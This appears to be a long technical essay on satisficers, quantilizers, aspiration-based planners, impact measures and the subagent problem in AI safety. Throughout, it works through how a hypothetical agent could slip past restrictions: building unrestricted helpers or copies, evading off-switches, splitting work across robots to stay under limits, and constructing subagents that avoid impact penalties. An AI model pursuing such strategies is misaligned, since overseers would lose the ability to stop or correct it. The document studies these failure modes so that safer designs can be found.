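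A satisficer with a threshold of 9 might face four possible outcomes and pick at random among those that reach the threshold. In one of the four, people have switched the agent off. Two of the outcomes have a utility of 10 and the other two fall short, so there are six ways to place the two tens. In three of them the switched-off outcome gets a 10, and the agent ends up there half the time. In the other three it never does. No arrangement makes shutdown the likelier result, because the agent is still running in three of the four outcomes.

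Lowering an agent's ambitions doesn't remove the tendency Turner found in maximisers. This result has the same weakness Thorstad identified in the earlier one, because it relies on counting possible goals and designers don't choose goals at random. It also depends on how the satisficer breaks ties. The example wouldn't apply to a satisficer that chose the least disruptive acceptable outcome, if somebody could define that.

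### A ceiling as well as a floor

A satisficer can become a maximiser because its rule sets a minimum expected utility but no maximum, so the highest expected utility always satisfies it. Armstrong's *doubly bounded satisficer*, described in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), adds an upper bound, so the agent aims to keep its expected utility between two bounds. Becoming a maximiser could push its expected utility above the upper bound, which gives the agent a reason not to become one.

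For illustration, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and pick one of them as its utility. Always picking the higher gives an average of 2/3, and picking at random gives 1/2. Suppose the designer asks for an average within a hair of 25/48, which is slightly more than 1/2. The agent can achieve this by taking the higher number when both exceed 1/2 and choosing at random the rest of the time. Armstrong observed that no natural utility function would make a maximiser behave like this. (His post gives the average as 19/48. That can't be right, because this policy never does worse than choosing at random, which already averages 24/48.)

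In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong imagined an agent that must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, one of which disappears at random before it chooses between the remaining two. The agent can meet its goal by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages exactly 5. These preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago. The traveller wastes fuel as a result, but this agent stays within its required range, which it could not do with any consistent ranking of the three actions. The case is a counterexample to the claim that almost any self-modifying agent will turn itself into an expected utility maximiser.

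The ceiling achieves much less as a safety measure. It limits expected utility, which an agent can lower by adding a chance of failure to an extreme plan. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the band is 0.75 to 0.85, the agent could build a maximiser that is sure to score 1 and attach a device with a 20% chance of wrecking it at the start. The expected utility is then 0.8, which is inside the band, but the maximiser still has an 80% chance of running unhindered. The gamble on 10^101 paperclips also passes if the band is nine to eleven expected paperclips. Armstrong identified this failure himself, describing it as a mixture of an extreme policy and a random inefficient one. He also wrote in the comments that the design is highly unstable and will usually modify itself into something else very quickly.

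The doubly bounded satisficer therefore avoids one route to becoming a maximiser, but the design doesn't cover successors the agent might build. Armstrong offered it as a curiosity and said it wasn't directly useful for anything. When introducing it, he also said that ordinary satisficers are neither reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximisers, nor reflectively stable, because they can design successors that aren't satisficers.

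### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits what an agent may do to reach "enough". It starts from an ordinary range of actions, such as everything a human in its position might do, each weighted by how likely the human is to do it. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the human, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches a maximiser confined to things a human might do.

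The safety guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the ordinary range and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the best fraction $q$ and scaling the probabilities back up to a total of one multiplies each of them by at most $1/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{and so} \quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

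A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the ordinary range of actions. Suppose there are a million equally likely actions, and the one with the highest expected utility is a disaster that the utility function doesn't account for. A maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random from the best ten thousand, so it picks the disaster one time in ten thousand, even if nobody had foreseen it. A comment under *Explained simply: quantilizers* singles out Taylor's proof that, if designers know only that the ordinary behaviour has limited expected harm, no other method achieves more utility for the same worst-case expected harm.

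Real training methods use a distantly related idea, as the same comment points out. When companies train language models on human feedback, they usually penalize the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another on average. Limiting this average constrains the model much less than quantilizing does. The quantilizer in the example has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the ordinary range. A different policy with the same divergence could choose the one-in-a-million disaster about 38% of the time.

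The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines actions that can have unrecorded benefits as well as unrecorded harms. If the benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee fails, because great benefits and great harms might cancel out in the ordinary range of actions, making its average look fine, while the quantilizer happens to concentrate on the harmful ones.

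Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score the agents received differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward when the designer wanted it to travel. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the robot leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers worked from recorded human play and outperformed the maximisers in every task. They clearly beat plain imitation of the humans only with the hopping robot at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

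Taylor's design has a direct answer to Armstrong. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, maximising may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer will rarely hand decisions to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre compared with the ordinary range, even when it would raise expected utility. If one engineer in a million would respond to a request for paperclips by launching a powerful maximiser, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do so at most once in ten thousand requests.

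This is the first of these repairs to count against building a successor at all. But it covers only successors that are rare among ordinary plans, and engineers often write programs that run unattended. The quantilizer can choose a plan without a working off-switch up to a hundred times as often as people do. If one in twenty ordinary plans leaves behind a factory program with no working off-switch, the bound on the probability of choosing such a plan is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The quantilizer may well choose such plans more often than people do, since an uninterrupted factory makes more paperclips.

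Repetition weakens the bound further. Suppose a harmful project takes three steps, and a human would take each one time in a hundred and all three one time in a million. A quantilizer that uses $q = 0.1$ at every step may be ten times more likely than a human to take each step, and so a thousand times more likely to finish. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, with a calculation not much harder than ordinary optimisation. But the extension assumes that harms are independent in a way that a helper left running from one decision to the next could easily violate.

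Designers also have to choose the ordinary range and the value of $q$. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of how designers would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. The choice of range also determines whether Turner's theorem applies. His paper covers quantilizers as well as satisficers, but it assumes they draw from a range in which every outcome is equally likely. Outcomes are not equally likely in a range based on people who seldom seize power, so the theorem gives no reason to expect power-seeking from the kind of quantilizer Taylor had in mind.

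### Aspirations and risk aversion

Satisficers and quantilizers both still rank actions by a utility function. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, proposed a planner that doesn't use one. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads the project behind it. The user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for one or more measured quantities. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. Its task is to make the expected totals fall inside the set, and it has no reason to raise or lower them further.

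With a single quantity, the method works roughly like this. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation and after each action. It then picks any action as a candidate. Suppose it aspires to an expected ten paperclips, and the candidate leads to an expected total between 12 and 20. The agent pairs the candidate with another action that leads to between 4 and 8, and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. It aims for 12 if it takes the first action and 8 if it takes the second, which gives an expectation of ten. The chosen action's target becomes the aspiration for the next step, and the agent repeats the procedure. Dima and colleagues prove that this always fulfils an achievable aspiration, provided the agent's model of the world is correct and the agent can never return to an earlier situation.

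The agent's freedom to choose among candidates leaves room for safety rules. One rule steers the agent away from situations in which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. Another keeps it close to a default behaviour, as a quantilizer's ordinary range does. Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising the measures behind these rules, because that would bring back the extreme optimisation they were trying to avoid. They suggest using the measures to weight a random choice instead, reasoning that a random adequate action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

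An aspiration is still a condition on expected totals, and a plan that works through another agent can meet it. The agent could complete its task by starting a paperclip factory and sabotaging it just enough to bring the expected number of paperclips down to ten. The rule about unpredictability might discourage this while the factory's outcome is uncertain. It wouldn't discourage building a helper that was certain to cover a continent in paperclips, because that outcome is easy to predict. The algorithm has no further condition against causing other agents to maximise or to run unchecked, which it would need to rule out such a helper.

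Forethought's more recent *Risk-Averse AIs* keeps the maximiser but recommends that companies try to make AI systems risk-averse in resources, so that each further unit is worth less to the system than the one before. Such a system would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of controlling everything, so people could pay it to cooperate even if its goals were bad. Forethought's researchers think this kind of caution is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. In a reply to a reader who brought up quantilizers, one of them noted that risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, and said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

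A risk-averse system escapes Armstrong's argument because it is still a maximiser. It has nothing to gain from becoming a bolder agent, and if it builds a helper, it has reason to make the helper cautious too, since a reckless one would gamble with resources the system wants to keep. Of all the designs here, it is the most likely to build helpers that share its attitude to risk. But its caution also gives it a reason to leave out an off-switch, because a helper that people can't stop is a more certain source of paperclips.

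## Why building another agent gets round restrictions on the first

A satisficer can meet its threshold by starting a maximiser, and an agent penalised for each recount can leave the recounting to an unpenalised program. Armstrong called the general difficulty behind such cases the subagent problem. An AI could achieve many different goals by building a powerful subagent with the same goal and letting it take over the surroundings, and restrictions on the AI usually don't cover the subagent. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (Armstrong, 2015), he wrote that installing an off-switch is trivial and that designers can motivate an AI to let people use it. He thought the real obstacle was that switching off the original AI achieves little once its subagents are at work.

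### Three rules that a helper escapes

Suppose an agent has to put ten paperclips in a tray using at most one kilowatt-hour of electricity. It could use half of this to place the paperclips and half to write a program that keeps checking them with electricity from another source. The agent itself would stay within its limit, and the plan has a higher expected utility than doing all the checking within that limit.

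Armstrong added the condition that the agent must be able to build the subagent within the limit. This gives designers some hope, because a budget big enough to make ten paperclips may be too small to design a capable machine. But the budget has to cover the task, and hiring a contractor by email may use less electricity than bending the wire. The designer could also count the electricity used by the agent's helpers against its budget, but would then have to decide whether the contractor is a helper.

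Building another agent also gets round an order to stay in one place. A system confined to a sealed computer can remain there while it works out how to create an unconfined copy of itself.

The rule "stop when done" can make a helper more valuable to an agent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody knocks the tray over during the night. An agent that stays on can refill it. An agent that must switch itself off after the last paperclip can't, so its expected utility is 0.95. Leaving a helper to watch the tray raises that to nearly 1. The agent therefore builds the helper and switches itself off as instructed, but the rule gives it no reason to make the helper stop too.

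A designer might try to prevent subagents from continuing a destroyed agent's work by requiring that the agent have no influence on the world if somebody destroys it. Armstrong argued that the agent would then have a reason to build powerful subagents that carefully reverse their own effects if it is destroyed. This complies with the rule, yet the subagents can do as much as they like until then. Reversing everything is difficult, so the agent has more reason to build strong subagents than weak ones. The rule also allows the subagents to defend the agent, and if they succeed, they may never have to reverse anything.

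### What counts as a subagent

The obvious fix is to forbid subagents, but that requires defining them, which Armstrong thought almost impossible. A subagent might be a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. It could even be hard to tell whether a pile of rocks with water running through it is conceptual art or a slow computer.

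He considered defining subagents by how much information they process, and tried the idea on an example. An agent named Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door seals the others forever. Clippy is about to go to sleep, and a few seconds later somebody will announce where the paperclip is. Clippy can program a simple robot to open a door. The robot has a 1% chance of success if it picks a door at random, and a 100% chance if it records the announcement and acts on it.

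The two robots differ, but many other robots are possible between them. For example, if the doors are numbered from 00 to 99, a robot might hear only part of the announcement. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities, so identifying one door in a hundred takes about 6.64 bits.

| What the robot uses from the announcement | Bits | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
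| Nothing | 0 | 1% |
| Whether the number is odd or even | 1 | 2% |
| The first digit | 3.32 | 10% |
| Both digits | 6.64 | 100% |

Armstrong proposed setting the bottom of a scale of information processing at a robot that chooses at random, and the top at a robot that Clippy moves into and controls completely. A designer can then compare how much information two robots process, but still has to choose how much processing makes a robot a subagent.

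Suppose the designer forbids any helper that uses more than four bits. Clippy can build two robots instead. If the doors are on ten floors, ten to a floor, one robot listens for the first digit and sends the lift to that floor, and the other listens for the second digit and chooses a door there. Each uses 3.32 bits, within the limit, and together they find the paperclip every time. The designer could apply the limit to the combined bits of robots that work together, but would then need to define "working together". An agent that does better with a subagent has a reason to search for arrangements the definition misses, so a small gap can be as bad as a large one.

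The amount of information processing also fails to track danger. Armstrong added a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot that persuades the guard to let it through needs a great deal of information processing. A robot with a cannon needs only enough to aim, and one with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking. A limit on information processing would therefore push Clippy towards the bomb. Armstrong suspected that the approach would fail on its own.

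The best definition Armstrong had found was that a subagent is a reactive intelligence with planning abilities. Such an agent would divert a meteor heading for Earth, for example, so a large natural event would end up having little effect. But an AI that knew the definition could program its subagents not to react in the way described. Armstrong also worried about stranger loopholes. The AI might come to believe that an alien agent on an asteroid will take over the solar system in the AI's favour if, and only if, the alien detects no subagent on Earth. The AI could then obey the rule and still get the outcome the rule was meant to prevent.

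### Later definitions of an agent

Researchers have since defined agents more carefully, mostly for purposes other than banning them. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right over ice to get cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse does best by going right, even though it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If somebody starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it goes left, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't count, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

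Clippy's listening robot doesn't count as an agent under this test. If somebody rewired the building so that each handle opened the door next to it, the robot would still pull the handle with the announced number. A ban on building agents in this sense would therefore permit the robot, even though it finds the paperclip every time. Kenton and colleagues handle similar cases by counting the process that created a system as part of it. A thermostat on its own is not an agent, since it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but the thermostat and its designers together are one, because they would have designed it differently for such a heater. By that standard, Clippy and its robot together are an agent, but so are any maker and any tool it designs, so a ban on that basis would also prohibit thermostats.

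The definition is also hard to apply to a real machine. It relies on separating the ordinary variables in a causal model, such as where the mouse goes, from variables that describe how the others work, such as the mouse's decision rule. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that people can write essentially the same model with or without that separation, and that the method finds an agent in one version and none in the other. Ryan Carey made the related point in an online comment that using the definition on a physical system requires first knowing what counts as its policy.

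Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition of agency can avoid choices by an observer, who has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in finding the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. On one reading, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that this turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective. They look inside the system instead, and propose, only as a necessary condition, that an agent must be able to change how it transforms information in response to its own past activity. A ban based on this condition would cover some adaptive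 systems that are not agents, and would permit a paperclip machine that copies itself by a fixed procedure.

A designer has this problem whichever side is right. A scientist studying thermostats can choose the description that explains most and change it later, but a designer writing a ban has to choose one description in advance. A maximiser subject to the ban will then choose the best plan that the description doesn't cover.

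### Looking for influence instead

Armstrong had earlier suggested identifying whatever has the most influence over the future, without asking whether it is an agent. *Detecting agents and subagents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a hypothetical snapshot of the world taken when a superintelligent AI starts running. A hypothetical resource-gathering agent studies the snapshot and is allowed to pass a small amount of information from it to a copy of itself. The most useful information would almost certainly be that a powerful rival exists.

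The same test might reveal subagents. If importance suddenly jumps from one place to another, the original AI may have built something powerful in the new place. The test could also show whether the original AI still controls a subagent, because changing the original AI's goals would still greatly change the future only if it were in control.

Armstrong looked for ways an AI could cheat his definition. The AI could base its behaviour on a calculation from the position of every atom in the solar system, so that every atom would seem important. He proposed comparing this with a world without the AI, where the atoms' positions would matter much less. The AI could also spread its influence over many independent subagents, so he would look for a strong concentration of importance that later disperses. One reader observed that this defines powerful things, not agents. That may be closer to what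 a designer needs, but measuring importance requires predicting the entire future under several hypothetical changes, and Armstrong himself called the definition underspecified.

He then distinguished four points at which designers might control subagents: their existence, creation, influence and independence. Designers could try to prevent subagents from existing by requiring the AI to leave no disruptive or detectable effects, since a working subagent would be one. (Impact measures, which penalize an AI for changing the world, develop this idea and have gaps of their own.) They could block creation by limiting the AI to a fixed set of outputs. A system that can answer only yes or no can't start a program on a server, although a million such answers could encode a 125-kilobyte program if somebody collected them and ran it. This restriction is the easiest of the four to check, but it rules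 out AI systems that write software and operate equipment, which people want.

Limiting influence allows subagents to exist as long as they make little difference. The designer no longer has to define a subagent, but does need a formal measure that matches the ordinary idea of influence. Armstrong warned that if the measure has a loophole, having subagents still around would be bad. Limiting independence means keeping subagents loyal to the original agent and making them stop when it stops. This would require a precise definition of an agent's death, which Armstrong said nobody had.

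### Whether the maker can trust what it builds

A subagent might serve its maker badly, and a sensible maker would allow for that. A reader of *The subagent problem is really hard* pointed out that humans are powerful minds who have great trouble making subagents, since the whole problem of AI safety comes from people trying to make one. Armstrong replied that people would be considerably better at making subagents if they could copy their brains and modify them at will.

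An AI can probably copy itself easily, and it doesn't have to take much on trust with an exact copy because it already knows the design. But the copy inherits the AI's restrictions. Removing them without damaging the copy's abilities or goal may require training, and the AI then faces the same problem its own designers faced. This is an obstacle for an AI that wants an unrestricted helper. Inherited restrictions do less to protect an energy budget, since ten exact copies allowed one kilowatt-hour each can use ten kilowatt-hours between them.

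The difficulty is greatest when the helper is more intelligent than its maker. *Embedded Agency* says the maker has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but the successor has all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent. The maker can't predict every action of such a successor, so it has to rely on a more general understanding of it. *Vingean reflection* compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched for moves, which gave them good grounds to believe it was trying to win.

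Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that this kind of trust is surprisingly hard for an agent that relies on proof. Such an agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. If it is considering a successor that works the same way, it needs an argument like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if it proves that the action serves the goal.
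2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

The trouble is in step 2. If the successor reasons from the same axioms as its maker, the maker has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. It states that if a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$ itself:

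$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } \vdash P$$

Here $\vdash$ means that the system proves what follows, and $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable in the system. Let $P$ be the statement that two and two make five. An agent that could prove step 2 for every statement could prove it for this one. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that two and two make five, so its proofs would be worthless. A consistent agent therefore can't prove step 2 for a successor whose reasoning is as strong as its own, even if the successor is sound. It may be able to do so for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only one with still weaker axioms, and so on.

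The same obstacle affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief that are widely used in game theory, computer science and philosophy. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent for agents that reason about their own reasoning, and offers two alternatives that avoid the problem.

An agent that accepts good odds in place of proof is in a better position. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recalls that Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper sketches first positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. One concerns an agent that chooses in advance how it will respond to everything it might observe. If only outward behaviour affects its utility, every policy that involves rewriting itself has a counterpart that behaves identically without the rewrite,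 so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no version of the agent has to trust another. An agent that chooses one action at a time has to trust its other versions, and can get stuck with a worse outcome. In their example, an agent must choose a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, and it would do better to rewrite itself. To prove that such an agent won't rewrite itself, they have to assume that situations like this don't arise. Both results concern an agent changing its own later choices, so they don't give it a reason not to build a separate machine.

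A maximiser weighs doubt about a helper like any other risk. Suppose an agent on a tight energy budget has a 95% chance of success alone. A helper would raise this to 99.9%, unless the helper's goal drifts, in which case the task fails. With a 2% risk of drift, building the helper gives an expected utility of 0.98 × 0.999, or about 0.979, so the agent builds it. With a 10% risk, the expected utility falls to about 0.899, so the agent works alone.

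An agent's distrust of helpers offers the most protection against endless checking, because an agent that is almost sure of its paperclips would gain too little from a helper to justify even a small risk that it ruins them. The agent may still be able to build something simpler, such as a program that watches the tray through a camera and can't touch it, or use more resources to test the helper first. The agent also considers only what happens to the tray, so it would rate a helper that is completely reliable about paperclips as perfect even if that helper were disastrous for everybody nearby.

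Demski and colleagues want better methods for trusting successors, partly so that an AI's safeguards last as it changes. But an AI whose goal doesn't include those safeguards could use the same methods to preserve its goal without them. If it predicts that goals could drift, it has a reason to build a helper whose goal nothing can change, which means people can't change it either.

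## Penalties for changing the world, and how a subagent avoids them

An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world, so a designer can use one without first deciding what counts as a subagent. In principle, a change carries the same penalty whether the agent makes it with its own arm, through a contractor or through a program on a distant server. A subagent powerful enough to matter would change a lot, so the penalty ought to discourage the agent from building it.

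The usual form, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) present it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracts a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The agent can still make an irreversible change if the reward outweighs the penalty. An agent crossing a room loses only a moment by walking around a vase, so a modest penalty is enough to stop it from breaking the vase. An agent asked for an omelette gains more reward from making it than it loses for breaking the eggs, so it can still do the task, which a flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent.

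A penalty for changing the world covers actions that a penalty on each recount misses, such as building a laboratory to check ten paperclips, which changes the world a good deal and gains the agent almost nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) rely on this imbalance in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They want the task utility to have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and the penalty to have no maximum, so that no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact.

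### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. But the world also changes by itself, which gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. The customer eating the dish would be irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt.

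A never-acted baseline compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of this baseline in which the AI never switches on. They make that a real possibility by passing the starting signal through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

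*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has nothing to gain by undoing it. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Putting a vase on the belt harms nothing on that step, and by the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the breakage is part of the baseline. Both research groups therefore also simulate what would happen if the agent stayed idle for some time after each choice.

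Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so a penalty measured against doing nothing wouldn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee over the seats. Under the stepwise baseline, an idle agent is never penalized, whatever is happening around it, which matters a great deal once it has a subagent.

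### Three measures of distance

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions", describes the world by a huge number of unrelated facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The facts needn't matter to anybody, but there must be so many of them that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some. If $V_w$ is the full list of answers in world $w$, and $X$ is the event that the AI switches on, the penalty is

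$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The penalty counts only changes that the AI could predict. If the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter who then swings a close election, the consequences are large, but the AI could not have foreseen them and the probabilities hardly change.

In this form, the formula can give a tiny penalty to a large change. It uses only the largest change in the probability of any single combination of answers, and with billions of questions every combination is extremely unlikely. If an AI moved the world from one set of a million equally likely combinations to an entirely different million, its penalty would be one millionth. Adding up the differences across all combinations would avoid this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula.

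They were more worried that a low-impact AI would be useless. A designer could start with a severe penalty and gradually relax it until the AI did something, but a single small relaxation might take the AI straight from inaction to disaster. In one of their remedies, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and judges its impact as if the other AI were switched off. With the other AI off, the laser would miss, so supplying the coordinate counts as low impact. This works only while neither AI can see that the other is running.

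Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at the options that remain open. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if getting there takes longer, and 0 if it is impossible. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

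A world containing only two vases has four states. If we ignore the time it takes to break a vase, the agent can reach all four while both vases are whole. After it breaks one it can reach two, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, would be at its maximum after the first vase broke, and the agent would have no reason to spare the second.

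Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ and from then on pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues define

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

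where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. They divide this by the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ and multiply it by a weight $\lambda$. Suppose idleness would leave 4 and 6 units attainable on two auxiliary goals, while smashing a machine would leave 1 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, divided by 10, or 0.4 before weighting. A broken machine is bad for many goals, probably including whatever goal the designers should have given the agent in the first place, and the agent doesn't need to know which goal that is.

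AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A switched-off agent can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the off-switch greatly increases what the agent could achieve, and AUP penalises that increase. A measure that counted only losses would let the agent escape shutdown without a penalty.

### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure on a simple learning agent in small grid games. They scored the results from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best, averaged over 20 runs. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0 because they took the dish. In the vase game, the standard form of relative reachability scored 0 with the never-acted baseline, while every measure did well with the stepwise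 baseline. In another game, the shortest path pushed a box permanently into a corner, and both measures led the agent to take the longer path under all three baselines.

For each game, the researchers picked the best of eight penalty weights, using a score hidden from the agent. The results therefore come from a penalty tuned with hindsight that a designer facing a new task wouldn't have.

Turner and colleagues used five grid games and 30 random auxiliary goals, although five goals were enough. A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead passed all five games, including one in which the agent could disable its off-switch. The agent left the switch alone even though the penalty did not explicitly mention shutdown. Relative reachability failed the off-switch game and the vase game.

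A version of AUP that learned by trial and error disabled the switch. It compared each action with idling for one step, and because it could still disable the switch after idling, the comparison showed little difference. If the auxiliary goal is to stay on, the one-step penalty is 1 at the discount rate used in these experiments, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley described avoiding side effects as a large and unsolved problem, and built a test for it from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). These tasks had billions of possible states, while the earlier grid games had dozens. The agent earned points for creating grey cells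 or removing red ones, and a hidden score measured how much it disturbed green patterns that weren't part of its reward. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a small neural network trained on images from random exploration.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to the same learner without a penalty | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
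| Create grey cells while yellow ones spread at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in the second and fourth tasks. But when yellow cells were spreading, the agent under that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage was therefore greatest where the world changed by itself, as the real one does. However, the agents were tested in the same worlds they had trained in, and the AUP agent stopped moving when the researchers made the penalty's weight large enough.

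None of these tests offered the agent a subagent to build.

### A subagent that leaves its maker's abilities unchanged

Armstrong worried that AUP measures what *the agent* could do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020), a robot earns its task reward when any robot presses a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, which the robot could reach in eight turns. If each turn's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for the red button is $0.9^8$, or about 0.430. With the never-acted baseline, the robot incurs a penalty whenever it gets closer to the red button than eight turns away.

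The short route to the blue button passes the red one. Beside the red button, the robot's attainable utility would be 0.9, a penalty of 0.47 for that turn alone. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot takes a 28-turn detour instead, which reduces its task reward to $0.9^{28}$, or 0.052. But the robot can build a second robot from parts nearby. The second robot can take the short route in nine turns while the first stays eight turns from the red button, so the first robot's attainable utility stays at 0.430. Even if building the second robot takes five turns, the task reward is $0.9^{14}$, or 0.229, more than four times the reward from the detour.

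The maker also has to avoid a penalty for building the subagent, since a useful one would add to the maker's own abilities. Whether it avoids the penalty depends on what the subagent would do if the maker tried to reach the red button. Suppose the subagent could reach the button in three turns.

| If the maker went for the red button, the subagent would... | Maker's attainable utility | Penalty |
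|---|---|---|
| (no subagent) | 0.430 | 0 |
| press it on the maker's behalf | 0.729 | 0.299 |
| block the way permanently | 0 | 0.430 |
| stand still | 0.430 | 0 |

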